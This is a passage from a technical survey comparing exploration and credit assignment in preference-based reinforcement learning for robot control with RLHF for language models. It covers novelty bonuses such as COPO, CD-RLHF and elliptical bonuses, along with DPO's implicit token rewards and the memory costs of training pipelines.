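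The time scales differ too. Meta-World episodes last at most 500 steps in the version that *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes. The segments being compared are much shorter. Lee and colleagues used 10 steps, *B-Pref* used 25, and Ni and colleagues used 50.

| | Meta-World task | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
| State | 39 numbers | The prompt and all tokens so far |
| Action | Four numbers between −1 and 1 | One token out of 50,257 (GPT-2) or about 256,000 (Gemma) |
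| Transition | A physics simulator computes the next state | The new token joins the end of the text |
| Horizon | At most 500 steps | Until the end token or a length limit |
| Unit compared | Two segments of 10 to 50 steps, which may start in different states | Two complete responses to the same prompt |
| Starting policy | A network with random weights | A pretrained language model, usually fine-tuned on good examples |

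The last row may matter as much as all the others, because a pretrained model already writes sensible text before anyone compares its outputs. The starting states also differ. In Lee and colleagues' Meta-World experiments, every episode of a task had the same starting position and goal, whereas a language model has to respond to many different prompts.

### Two meanings of a large action space

When people say that language models have a huge action space, they may mean that each step offers many tokens or that many responses are possible.

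The number of tokens is not a serious obstacle, because a language model's last layer outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software can use these scores to compute all 256,000 probabilities exactly at each step. Dividing each of the robot arm's four action dimensions into 22 or 23 bins gives a comparable number of distinct actions, between 234,000 and 280,000.

The number of responses is another matter. With 256,000 tokens, there are

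$$256{,}000^{100}\approx 10^{541}$$

sequences of 100 tokens. Xie and colleagues describe searching this space for informative responses as the central challenge of deliberate exploration in language models. Even GPT-2's smaller vocabulary gives about $10^{470}$ sequences.

But the robot's counts are also enormous. With only ten bins for each of the four action dimensions, there are $10^4$ actions per step and $10^{200}$ action sequences over a 50-step segment. A full 500-step episode has $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, far more than the number of 100-token responses. Finer bins or longer responses would change these totals, so the comparison depends largely on arbitrary choices.

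No algorithm could try even a tiny fraction of $10^{200}$ segments, yet PEBBLE learns from a few thousand comparisons. The number of segments therefore can't explain why exploration is manageable in control. That depends more on how much an algorithm can learn about the other segments from trying one.

### Why a few samples go a long way in control

A gripper that moves left by 0.50 ends up in almost the same place as one that moves left by 0.52, so a judgement about one movement is good evidence about the other.

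A smoothness assumption makes this precise. Suppose that changing every coordinate of an action by at most $d$ changes its reward by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$. With ten bins per dimension, each bin is 0.2 wide, so every action lies within 0.1 of the centre of its bin in each coordinate. The rewards at the $10^4$ centres therefore determine the reward of each of the infinitely many actions to within $0.1L$.

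States also change gradually. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) notes that successive observations in Meta-World are very similar because its dynamics are slow. Contact between objects is an exception, because a tiny difference in position can determine whether the gripper catches a handle or slides past it.

Coverage becomes even easier to measure when only a few state variables matter. SENIOR, for example, estimates density over the gripper's three coordinates alone. Dividing each coordinate into ten bins gives 1,000 cells. If the agent spread the 9,000 steps of initial exploration in Ni and colleagues' setup evenly across these cells, it would visit each one nine times. Many different movements lead to the same cell, and all of them count towards its coverage.

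These 1,000 cells leave out a lot, such as whether the door is open, but the algorithm can still use them to identify where the robot has rarely been.

### Why the same idea fails for text

Text also has an obvious measure of distance, edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The next example counts word-level edits, starting from "The bridge is safe to cross."

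| Second sentence | Edit distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is not safe to cross. | 1 | Opposite |
| You can walk over it without danger. | 7 | Nearly the same |

Inserting "not" into the first sentence reverses the answer, while the paraphrase replaces every word but keeps the meaning. If PEBBLE's log-distance reward used word-level edit distance, with the first sentence as the only neighbour, the reversal would receive a reward of log 1, or 0, and the paraphrase would receive log 7, or about 1.9. The policy would learn to reword its answers instead of finding different ones.

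Assuming that reward varies smoothly with edit distance would be equally misleading. If people strongly prefer the true statement about the bridge, the reward changes sharply over a single edit. The constant $L$ would then have to be so large that the reward of one text would barely constrain the rewards of its neighbours.

Token numbers don't measure how similar two tokens are either. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives each token an identification number, but tokens 4,031 and 4,032 may have nothing in common. Learned text representations are designed to provide a more meaningful distance.

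Another problem is that the states reachable from a prompt form a tree. In the token-level MDP, every state contains its entire history, so once two responses differ in one token, they can never reach the same state again, even if all their later tokens are identical. A robot arm, by contrast, can reach the same position by many routes, so experience from different attempts accumulates there.

Counting visits to exact states is almost useless for long responses because nearly every response counts as new, even one that differs from an earlier response only by a comma. An exploration method for text needs a way to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't, whereas a method for a robot arm can often use the coordinates already available.

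### What discrete actions do to the algorithms

SAC, the algorithm behind most of the control methods above, explores by adding random noise to its actions. For one action dimension, it computes

$$a=\tanh(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

where the policy network outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the hyperbolic tangent keeps the action between −1 and 1. A small $\sigma$ gives actions close to the policy's usual choice. Tokens have no equivalent of a small Gaussian perturbation, because there is nothing between one token and the next.

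Raising the sampling temperature makes a language model's responses more varied by making unlikely tokens more likely, but it doesn't keep them close to the original response. If each token has a 1% chance of being a poor choice, a response of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A poor token can change everything after it, because all later tokens depend on it.

In the formula for $a$, the action changes smoothly with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ once $\varepsilon$ has been drawn. SAC can therefore calculate how a small change in the policy would change the action and, in turn, the predicted return. If its Q-function predicts a higher return for moving slightly further left, the policy shifts left, even if the agent has never made that exact movement.

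This calculation does not work for a sampled token. A small change in the model's scores usually leaves the token unchanged but occasionally replaces it with a different one. The derivative is zero or undefined, so no gradient can pass directly through the sampling step.

Reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on a likelihood-ratio gradient instead. For a score $R$ that doesn't depend on the policy's weights $\theta$,

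$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The model's probabilities are smooth functions of its weights even though the sampled tokens are not. Training makes each sampled response more or less likely depending on its score, without calculating how the score would change if the text changed slightly.

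Suppose there are two responses with scores 2 and 1, and the policy generates the better one with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. At $\theta=0$ the probabilities are equal, and the true gradient of the expected score is 0.25. Sampling the better response gives a gradient estimate of 2 × 0.5 = 1, while sampling the other gives 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. These estimates average to 0.25, but each is off by 0.75, three times the true gradient.

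Subtracting a baseline from the scores reduces the noise in the estimates. With the mean score of 1.5 as the baseline, the estimates become 0.5 × 0.5 and −0.5 × (−0.5), both equal to 0.25. Most algorithms subtract a similar baseline, though some noise remains because real problems have many responses and no perfect baseline.

An exploration bonus for novelty or uncertainty, such as RUNE's, is easy to use with text because it doesn't need to be differentiable. The algorithm can compute it for a finished response and add it to the score. However, the gradient can't point towards a response that the policy hasn't sampled. The network may generalise from similar responses, but the policy must generate something with a high bonus before the bonus has any effect.

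DPO avoids the problem in another way, by treating the two responses in a comparison as fixed data and changing only their probabilities, so it needs no gradient through the sampling step. Online versions of DPO still have to sample new responses, so they face the same limit.

### Known transitions and free resets

A robot has to learn what its actions do, and PEBBLE's exploration phase is partly meant to give the agent experience of moving its body. A language model doesn't have to learn this, because adding a token to a text always produces that longer text. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that training therefore doesn't require exploring the environment's dynamics. It is still uncertain which responses people prefer.

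Known transitions also make it possible to return to any earlier state. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* that resetting a language model only requires feeding it a partial text. Most reinforcement learning work assumes that the agent must restart from an initial state. A simulator can often restore a saved state, but a physical robot can't, so SPEAR's experiments used manual resets.

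Resets can save a great deal of sampling. Suppose a policy writes an unusual opening once in 1,000 attempts and, after that opening, writes a particular continuation once in 100. Starting from the prompt, it needs 100,000 attempts on average to produce both. If the data already contains the opening, starting from the end of the opening reduces the average to 100.

Chang and colleagues use this in an algorithm called DR-PO. It picks a response from existing data, cuts it off at a random point and has the current policy complete it. A reward model scores the result, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy. On summarisation and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's outputs to those of DPO and of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the likelihood-ratio algorithm traditionally used for RLHF. DR-PO needed no more computation or memory than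 PPO.

Chang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, DR-PO learns a policy at least as good as any policy that the existing data cover, so the guarantee doesn't extend to behaviour outside the data. Resets make it easy to explore around a known text, but they don't supply openings that are missing from the data.

These advantages apply most clearly to a single response. In a conversation, the next state also depends on what the user writes. If a language model browses the web or runs a program, the next state also depends on what the website or program returns. The software can still store the conversation and continue from any point, but it can't compute a user's reply by appending a token, and it can't always undo an action on a website.

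### One action or hundreds?

*CPGD* (2025) contrasts the token-level MDP with a response-level version, in which the complete response is a single action. With one prompt and one response, this version has no transitions. Researchers call it a contextual bandit, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". The prompt is the context, each possible response is an arm, and pulling an arm gives one reward.

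Both views lead to the same KL-regularised objective. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Treating each token as an action changes credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions contributed to the result. Suppose a 100-token answer is wrong because of a mistake at token 60. If the algorithm treats the whole answer as one action, it makes all 100 tokens less likely, including the 59 before the mistake. With enough samples, correct answers that contain those 59 tokens offset this effect, but learning is slower.

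In control methods, the reward model helps determine which steps deserve credit. Because a segment's reward is a sum over steps, the reward model can distribute the total in whatever way best fits the comparisons, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain. If segments in which the gripper touches the handle are usually preferred, touching the handle gets a high reward. A language reward model usually gives one score to the complete response, even when the rest of the algorithm works token by token, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses.

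The problem is older than RLHF for large language models. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) discusses a chatbot that answers "I don't know" when asked for its name. A basic likelihood-ratio algorithm penalises every word equally, although "I" could also begin a good answer. One remedy was to complete each partial answer several times and average the scores. Another was to train a network to score partial answers directly, which was much faster but less accurate.

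PPO similarly trains a value network to predict the final score from the text so far, and credits a token if the predicted score rises after it. The value network can be as large as the policy, so group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative, does without it. GRPO instead samples several responses to a prompt and compares their scores. If one of four responses is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, standardising the scores gives the correct response an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage.

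In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that this turns the token-level MDP back into a bandit. On maths and number puzzles, they found that GRPO performed about as well as a simpler method that sampled responses, checked the answers and trained on both the right and the wrong ones. They conclude that the benefit of reinforcement learning in this setting comes from sampling and filtering rather than from credit assignment over time. If so, the choice of which responses to sample matters even more.

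They also argue that responses tend to grow longer during training because credit is divided equally among tokens. GRPO's original objective divides a response's advantage by its length, so long wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token than short ones. For example, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 has a weight of −0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long and −0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long.

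### Getting credit for tokens from comparisons of responses

DPO also compares complete responses, and *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) objects that such comparisons don't model preferences between partial responses. However, the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues shows that DPO can still assign credit to individual tokens. Let $s_t$ be the text before token $a_t$, and let $V^*(s_t)$ be the best achievable future reward from there, including the KL penalty. The optimal policy satisfies

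$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

The left-hand side is the token's implicit reward. It is positive if the token improves the outlook more than the reference model's average choice would, where the KL penalty determines how the average is taken.

For example, a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and a response consists of a city followed by a punctuation mark. "Canberra." has reward 2, "Canberra!" has reward 1, and both versions of "Sydney" have reward 0. The reference model chooses each option half the time, and β = 1. The value is 1.11 before the first token, 1.62 after "Canberra" and 0 after "Sydney". The implicit rewards are then:

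| Token | Implicit reward |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.62 − 1.11 = 0.51 |
| Sydney | 0 − 1.11 = −1.11 |
| Full stop after "Canberra" | 2 − 1.62 = 0.38 |
| Exclamation mark after "Canberra" | 1 − 1.62 = −0.62 |
| Either mark after "Sydney" | 0 |

The true reward came only at the end, but the implicit reward assigns the whole penalty for the wrong answer to the token "Sydney" and none to the punctuation after it. When we add up the implicit rewards over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the response's reward minus the value of the prompt. The value of the prompt is the β log Z(x) term that cancelled in the original derivation of DPO.

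Trained models only approximate this ideal. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate it by inserting a false salary and job level into a summary of a post about a job offer. A DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters gave the incorrect words distinctly different implicit rewards, while the rewards for most other words stayed nearly unchanged. This qualitative demonstration uses selected examples, so it doesn't show how reliably DPO finds mistakes.

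The cancellation depends on comparing complete responses to the same prompt. Robot segments usually begin in different states and stop before the end of the episode, so the values of their first and last states remain in the sum. DPO therefore doesn't carry over easily to control, because a direct copy would mix the reward earned during a segment with how promising those states are.

Resets are a more direct way to assign credit. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) return to a point inside a failed answer and sample several continuations. The continuations share the same beginning, so any difference in their results must come from the new tokens. The update changes only the probabilities of those tokens.

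Samanta and colleagues consider single tokens too small a unit when the reward comes only at the end, so they divide answers into reasoning steps. One version of their method resets to a random step. The other, SRPO, has the model find its first mistake and resets to just before it.

An analysis of an idealised algorithm that always knows which states leave room for improvement supports this. If the policy spends a fraction $p$ of its steps in such states, random resets need about $1/p^2$ times as many samples as the idealised algorithm, and their guaranteed improvement per update is about $p$ times as large. With $p$ = 0.1, random resets need 100 times as many samples for a tenth of the guaranteed improvement. The bounds also grow with the number of possible actions, which is enormous for reasoning steps, so they explain why the choice of reset point matters but don't predict how many samples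 real training needs.

SRPO outperformed GRPO on ten reasoning benchmarks. On a coding benchmark, it learned two to three times as fast as both GRPO and random resets. These results suggest that better credit assignment still helps, even if GRPO gets most of its benefit from sampling and filtering. But SRPO depends on how well the model locates its mistakes. Continuations from correct beginnings succeeded nearly twice as often as those from beginnings that already contained an error.

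A program can check the answers to all these tasks. A reward model trained on comparisons could score the continuations in the same way, because each one still forms a complete response to the original prompt. But small differences in score might reflect the reward model's errors rather than differences in quality.

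## Can novelty be measured for text?

Comparing words is a poor way to detect novelty, but an algorithm can compare a language model's hidden states instead. The model computes a hidden state at each token it reads. Like a robot's coordinates, a hidden state is a list of numbers, often several thousand, and the model uses it to predict the next token. Texts that call for similar continuations tend to have similar hidden states. Researchers have adapted three novelty signals used in control to work with hidden states: visit counts, prediction error and distance between representations.

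### Counting responses that never recur

Count-based exploration gives a state a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits, so the bonus falls from 1 after one visit to 0.1 after a hundred. For long responses, $N$ would almost never exceed 1. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang et al., 2025) therefore uses a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often something similar has appeared.

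Their estimate comes from a coin-flipping network:

1. Each time a response appears in the data, the algorithm flips a coin and records +1 or −1 as its label. A repeat of the same response gets a fresh flip.
2. A small network learns to predict the label from the response's hidden state. The labels are random, so the prediction with the smallest squared error for a response seen $N$ times is the average of its $N$ labels.
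3. The algorithm squares the prediction to estimate $1/N$.

After one flip, the average is +1 or −1 and its square is 1. After four flips of +1, +1, −1 and +1, the average is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. Other sequences can give different squares, but the expected square after four flips is 1/4. The network predicts 20 coins at once, and averaging the 20 squares reduces the noise.

This still assumes that responses recur. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026), which applies the same kind of network to language-model reasoning, notes that nearly every hidden state may also be unique, but the method still works because the network is too small to memorise the random labels. Bai and colleagues' network has about 130,000 weights, while a round of training uses roughly 20,000 responses with 20 labels each. Responses with similar hidden states get similar predictions, so their labels average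 out as if they belonged to one response. Ten paraphrases can therefore each have a pseudo-count near ten, even though none appeared twice.

The estimate should be large for a response unlike anything in the data, but no term in the loss makes it large. The network has to extrapolate, just as a reward model does for behaviour that nobody compared.

Bai and colleagues add the bonus to online DPO. Their method, COPO, maximises

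$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right],$$

where $N(x,y)$ is the pseudo-count of a prompt and response together, α sets the strength of the bonus, and λ is a small constant. They derive the bonus from an optimistic objective, assuming that the true reward is a linear function of fixed features.

They ran three rounds on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts with a pair of responses to each. In every round, the current policy wrote one new response per prompt. A reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, rather than a person, ranked it against the existing pair, and the best and worst of the three became the new comparison. The policy always chose its most probable token, so there was no passive exploration.

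The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds. This benchmark compares a model's answers with reference answers.

| Base method | Without the count bonus | With the count bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, Zephyr-7B | 22.2% | 26.9% |
| Online DPO, Llama-3-8B | 33.2% | 35.5% |
| Online DPO, Llama-3-8B, 20% of the data | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| Online KTO | 35.9% | 37.1% |

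Bai and colleagues trained all the weights in the baselines but only a small set of added weights in COPO, so the DPO rows don't isolate the effect of the bonus. They varied α on Llama-3-8B and got 33.8% at 0.01, 35.5% at 0.1 and 34.8% at 0.5, but they didn't run COPO with α = 0. The last row comes closest to a comparison with and without the bonus. It adds the bonus to KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and the score rises by 1.2 points. Without a spread across repeated runs, it is hard to say whether a difference of that size is more than chance.

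Two other results fit the coverage argument better. COPO's gain over online DPO was larger with a fifth of the data (3.6 points) than with all of it (2.4 points), as one would expect if the bonus makes up for missing data. COPO's lead over SELM, an optimistic method without counts, also grew from 0.9 to 2.6 points when a better judge, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, ranked the responses. Bai and colleagues suggest that more varied responses need a more accurate judge.

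*Count Counts* (2025) carries coin-flipping networks over to GRPO-style training on reasoning problems, using the hidden state at every token.

### Rewarding text that is hard to predict

Curiosity methods in control reward the agent when a network fails to predict the next state, but in text generation the next state is always known. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai et al., 2025) predicts the next hidden state instead.

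The hidden states $h_t$ come from the frozen reference model. One two-layer network, φ, encodes them, and another, $f$, predicts the next encoded state from the current one and the embedding $e(a_t)$ of the chosen token. The bonus is

$$r_t^{\text{int}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the policy's most probable token,}\\[2pt] \tfrac12\big\lVert f(\phi(h_t),e(a_t))-\phi(h_{t+1})\big\rVert & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

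The reference model's hidden state is a fixed function of the text, so there is nothing random to predict. The prediction error measures only how badly a small network imitates the larger reference model in a given context. It should shrink as similar contexts recur, which makes it behave somewhat like an inverse count of those contexts.

The condition in the formula removes the bonus from the most predictable choice, but it doesn't filter out nonsense. Suppose a policy has written "The robot opened the" and gives "door" a probability of 60%, "drawer" 30% and "sonnet" 0.01%. "Door" gets no bonus, while "drawer" and "sonnet" can both get one. The bonus for "sonnet" may well be larger because the network has been trained on few such continuations.

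Other parts of the training limit nonsense. The policy samples only from its 50 most probable tokens, so "sonnet" can't appear unless it is among them. The KL penalty and the reward model's score still apply, and the bonus has a weight of only 0.04 to 0.08.

These restraints are imperfect. In one published example, a model with 2 billion parameters summarised a post about paying for graduate school. Some of its summaries contained useful details that ordinary RLHF had left out. Another specified the writer's gender, which the post doesn't mention, and contained the non-word "grearndschools".

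Sun and colleagues compared their method, CD-RLHF, with ordinary PPO on summarisation and instruction following, using Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. To measure variety, they generated ten responses per prompt. With CD-RLHF's bonus, the share of distinct word sequences was 9% to 40% higher than with PPO across all eight combinations of model and task. The average reward-model score changed by between −0.03 and +0.16.

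Sun and colleagues' ablations support excluding the most probable token from the bonus. With this filter, about 20% of tokens were eligible. When they gave the bonus to every token in the summarisation task, variety stayed about the same, but Gemma-2B's reward-model score fell from 0.95 to 0.88. When they excluded the ten most probable tokens instead of one, about two-thirds of the gain in distinct word sequences remained, and the score stayed at 0.95.

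However, this experiment doesn't test the kind of coverage that matters for reward learning. The bonus made the outputs more diverse, but it couldn't improve the reward model, because that model was fixed before PPO began and nobody compared the more varied responses afterwards.

### Looking for new directions

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, need no additional trained network. They average a response's last-layer hidden states over all its tokens, compress the result with a random projection, and subtract the mean over the responses to the same prompt. This gives a vector $h$ for each response. If $h_1,\dots,h_n$ are the vectors already collected, the elliptical bonus for a new vector is

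$$b(h)=h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{n}h_jh_j^\top.$$

For example, in two dimensions suppose λ = 1 and three earlier responses all have the vector (1, 0). Then Σ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the bonus for $(h_1,h_2)$ is $h_1^2/4+h_2^2$.

| New vector | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/4 + 0 | 0.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36/4 + 0.64 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | 0 + 1 | 1.00 |

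The elliptical bonus gets its name because the vectors with equal bonuses form an ellipse. If the algorithm adds (0, 1) to the collection, the second diagonal entry of Σ becomes 2, and another response with that vector gets a bonus of only 0.5. If the collection contains only $N$ copies of a unit vector, the bonus for that vector is $1/(N+\lambda)$, the square of COPO's bonus. The elliptical bonus therefore works like a count in which vectors in related directions also count partially.

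In linear regression, the same quantity measures how uncertain a prediction is at a new point. If the reward were a linear function of $h$, a larger bonus would mean that the existing data leave the response's reward more uncertain.

Tuyls and colleagues first used the bonus for query selection. For most of their tasks, a model wrote 6,400 responses to each problem, the algorithm repeatedly picked the one with the largest bonus, and a program checked the picks until one was correct. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved on random picks by more than 50% on two sets of maths problems, a coding benchmark and a number puzzle. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states are less informative. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens was more than twice as efficient as using only the final token's.

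They then added the bonus to GRPO's reward, with a weight of 0.01, and trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on maths. Both versions used the same GRPO settings and three runs per task, so this comparison isolates the bonus better than COPO's. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Plain GRPO improved the success rate for small $k$ but fell below the untrained model for large $k$, because its attempts had become too alike. The bonus largely prevented this. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 80 attempts with the bonus were as likely to include a correct answer as 256 without it.

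All these tasks have answers that a program can check, and they involve no human preferences. A checker gives no credit to a wrong answer, however novel, whereas a reward model may overrate an unfamiliar response. Even with a checker, Tuyls and colleagues had to switch the bonus off whenever all eight sampled answers to a problem were wrong, because it hurt performance. Exploration seems most necessary on such problems, so the bonus is better at preserving several kinds of correct answer than at finding the first one.

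Later work extends the idea to tasks whose answers a program can't verify. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes the same elliptical bonus as an optional part of training. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies optimistic exploration to online preference learning, where the responses it encourages can be used in new comparisons.

### When the representation measures the wrong thing

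All three bonuses depend on which texts have hidden states that are far apart. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, one for style and one for whether a bridge is safe, and "The bridge is safe to cross" lies at (0, 0). A formal paraphrase lies at (1, 0), and the claim that the bridge is unsafe lies at (0, 0.2). With λ = 1, the elliptical bonus is 1 for the paraphrase and 0.04 for the claim that the bridge is unsafe. The bonus is therefore 25 times larger for the change in style, although a person would care far more about the change in safety.

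Multiplying the second coordinate by ten moves the reversal to (0, 2) and raises its bonus to 4. The bonus now favours the reversal, even though a linear reward model could still represent exactly the same rewards by dividing one weight by ten. With plenty of data in every direction, λ would hardly matter and the rescaling would cancel out. But Tuyls and colleagues compute the bonus from eight responses in at least 32 dimensions, so most directions contain no data.

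Control methods can train a representation to keep what the agent can influence. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes an elliptical bonus whose features come from an inverse-dynamics model, which predicts the action that led from one observation to the next. For text, predicting the action would be trivial, since the action is the last token.

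Bai and colleagues suspected that COPO's bonus encouraged longer responses, because a longer text can look novel, but the evidence for this is weak. In COPO's last round on Zephyr-7B, the average response grew by about 5% and the length-controlled win rate fell from 27.2% to 26.9%. However, online DPO without the bonus produced responses of nearly the same length, and COPO's responses on Llama-3-8B became shorter each round.

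Sun and colleagues' results suggest more clearly that a bonus can change wording more than meaning. In summarisation, RLHF made each model's responses less varied than they were after fine-tuning. The following table shows how much of the lost variety CD-RLHF restored, calculated from their published averages. Variety in wording is measured by the share of word sequences that are distinct, and variety in meaning by the average similarity between sentence embeddings, which are vectors another model computes to represent sentences.

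| Model | Lost variety in wording restored | Lost variety in meaning restored |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma-7B | 8% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51% | 11% |

Restoration in meaning was better on instruction following, between 17% and 48%. Sentence embeddings are also an imperfect measure, because the distances between them depend partly on the geometry of the embedding space.

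Incoherent text can also look novel. When Tuyls and colleagues generated their pool of responses at a high temperature, selecting by the bonus no longer helped. They suspect that garbled responses stood out in the representation but were no more likely to be correct.

The prompt's topic can distort the novelty measure mainly in COPO, which counts prompts and responses together. A dull answer to an unusual prompt may therefore get a low count and be treated as novel. Tuyls and colleagues compare only responses to the same prompt and subtract their mean, which removes most of the prompt's contribution.

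However, hidden states do capture some differences that matter. The elliptical bonus found correct answers with fewer checks, which it would not have done if it had picked up only style and length. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) also reports consistent improvements on checkable problems with several novelty bonuses. Its main bonus measures novelty as the error of small networks trained to copy the outputs of frozen random networks on the model's hidden states. The exact geometry may therefore matter less than the bridge example suggests, at least when a checker rejects wrong answers.

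A better representation would not remove every useless kind of novelty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a toy environment in which a count-based bonus favours watching a display of random labels over an inspection, because the display keeps producing less familiar observations. The agent learns nothing from them. A language model could similarly fill its stories with random names. Each story would be new, but comparing them would reveal little about what readers like.

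One remedy is to judge meaning directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) mentions a method that uses an external comparator to score semantic diversity. Another is to reward novelty only in good responses. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) treats a response as novel if it contains tokens that a frozen reference model finds improbable, but adds the bonus only when the answer is correct. This restored backtracking in the model's reasoning to its level before reinforcement learning. In preference-based learning, a reward model would have to determine which responses are good enough for the bonus, and it is least reliable on unfamiliar responses.

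### More variety or better responses?

The evidence that these bonuses increase variety is stronger than the evidence that people prefer the results. Sun and colleagues measured variety in several ways, and human annotators also found CD-RLHF's sets of responses more varied. GPT-4 preferred CD-RLHF's summaries to those of ordinary RLHF in 27 of 50 cases for Llama-3.2-3B, which is close to chance. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that GPT-4 scores out of ten, the four models gained between 0.1 and 0.5 points. These results suggest that the added variety did little harm to quality and may have improved it slightly.

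COPO has the more direct evidence on preferences, because its new responses become new comparisons and its win rates rise. But Bai and colleagues tracked novelty with the same coin-flipping network that supplied the bonus, so their novelty scores aren't an independent measure of diversity. They also didn't test, as Liang and colleagues did for RUNE, whether the new comparisons made the learned reward more accurate on a broad range of responses. Such a test would show whether the higher win rates came from better coverage or from some other effect of the bonus on training.

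## What do additional networks cost at language-model scale?

RUNE's disagreement bonus adds little overhead in a robot simulator because its reward networks are tiny. Each has about 143,000 weights, and the three that Liang and colleagues use fit into less than 2 MB. Three separate 9-billion-parameter reward models need 54 GB in total for their 16-bit weights alone, which is most of the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

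Those 54 GB of memory are a serious obstacle to using ensembles with language models, but the additional computing time is modest and can cost much less than the human labels it might save.

### Memory in a standard pipeline

Training with PPO involves four models. The policy and the value model learn, while the reference model and the reward model stay fixed. *MegaTrain* (2026) puts the memory for a trained parameter at 12 bytes or more: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the running averages that the optimiser Adam keeps. A fixed model needs only the 2 bytes for each weight. If all four models have 9 billion parameters, simple arithmetic gives:

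| Model | Weights | Gradients | Optimiser state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 18 GB | 18 GB | 72 GB | 108 GB |
| Value model | 18 GB | 18 GB | 72 GB | 108 GB |
| Reference model | 18 GB | – | – | 18 GB |
| Reward model | 18 GB | – | – | 18 GB |
| All four | 72 GB | 36 GB | 144 GB | 252 GB |

Many systems also keep a 32-bit copy of each trained weight, which would add another 72 GB.

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that training stores to calculate gradients. Activation memory grows with batch size and text length. For a model with 1 billion parameters, *A Memory Efficient Randomized Subspace Optimization Method for Training Large Language Models* (2025) shows that optimiser state takes a large share of memory at small batch sizes, while activations take nearly all of it at large ones. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) estimates that PPO with a 7-billion-parameter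 Llama model needs about 220 GB in total. The table's method gives 196 GB at that size, before activations.

Generation needs memory too, because the model caches its computations for earlier tokens. In a hypothetical model with 40 layers that each store 2,048 16-bit numbers per token, the cache for 128 responses of 1,000 tokens each would take up 21 GB.

An exploration method adds to the 252 GB as follows:

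| Addition | Additional memory |
|---|---|
| Two more reward models that only score responses | 36 GB |
| Three reward models in training at once, instead of one that only scores | 306 GB |
| A trained novelty network as large as the policy | 108 GB |
| A coin-flipping network like COPO's, with 130,000 weights | Less than 2 MB |

The last row applies only if a model in the pipeline already computes the hidden states that the small network takes as input. Developers can also avoid needing 306 GB of memory at once by training the reward models one after another, though this takes longer.

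Developers can also move data off the GPU. *RAST* (2025) describes keeping all optimiser state in CPU memory as common practice in reinforcement learning. In the example, that would free 144 GB of GPU memory but add time for moving data between the two.

### Why more scoring adds little time

*RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of RLHF's running time, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at 60–70%. The policy has to write one token at a time. *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward model uses the GPU far more efficiently because it reads a finished response in a single parallel pass.

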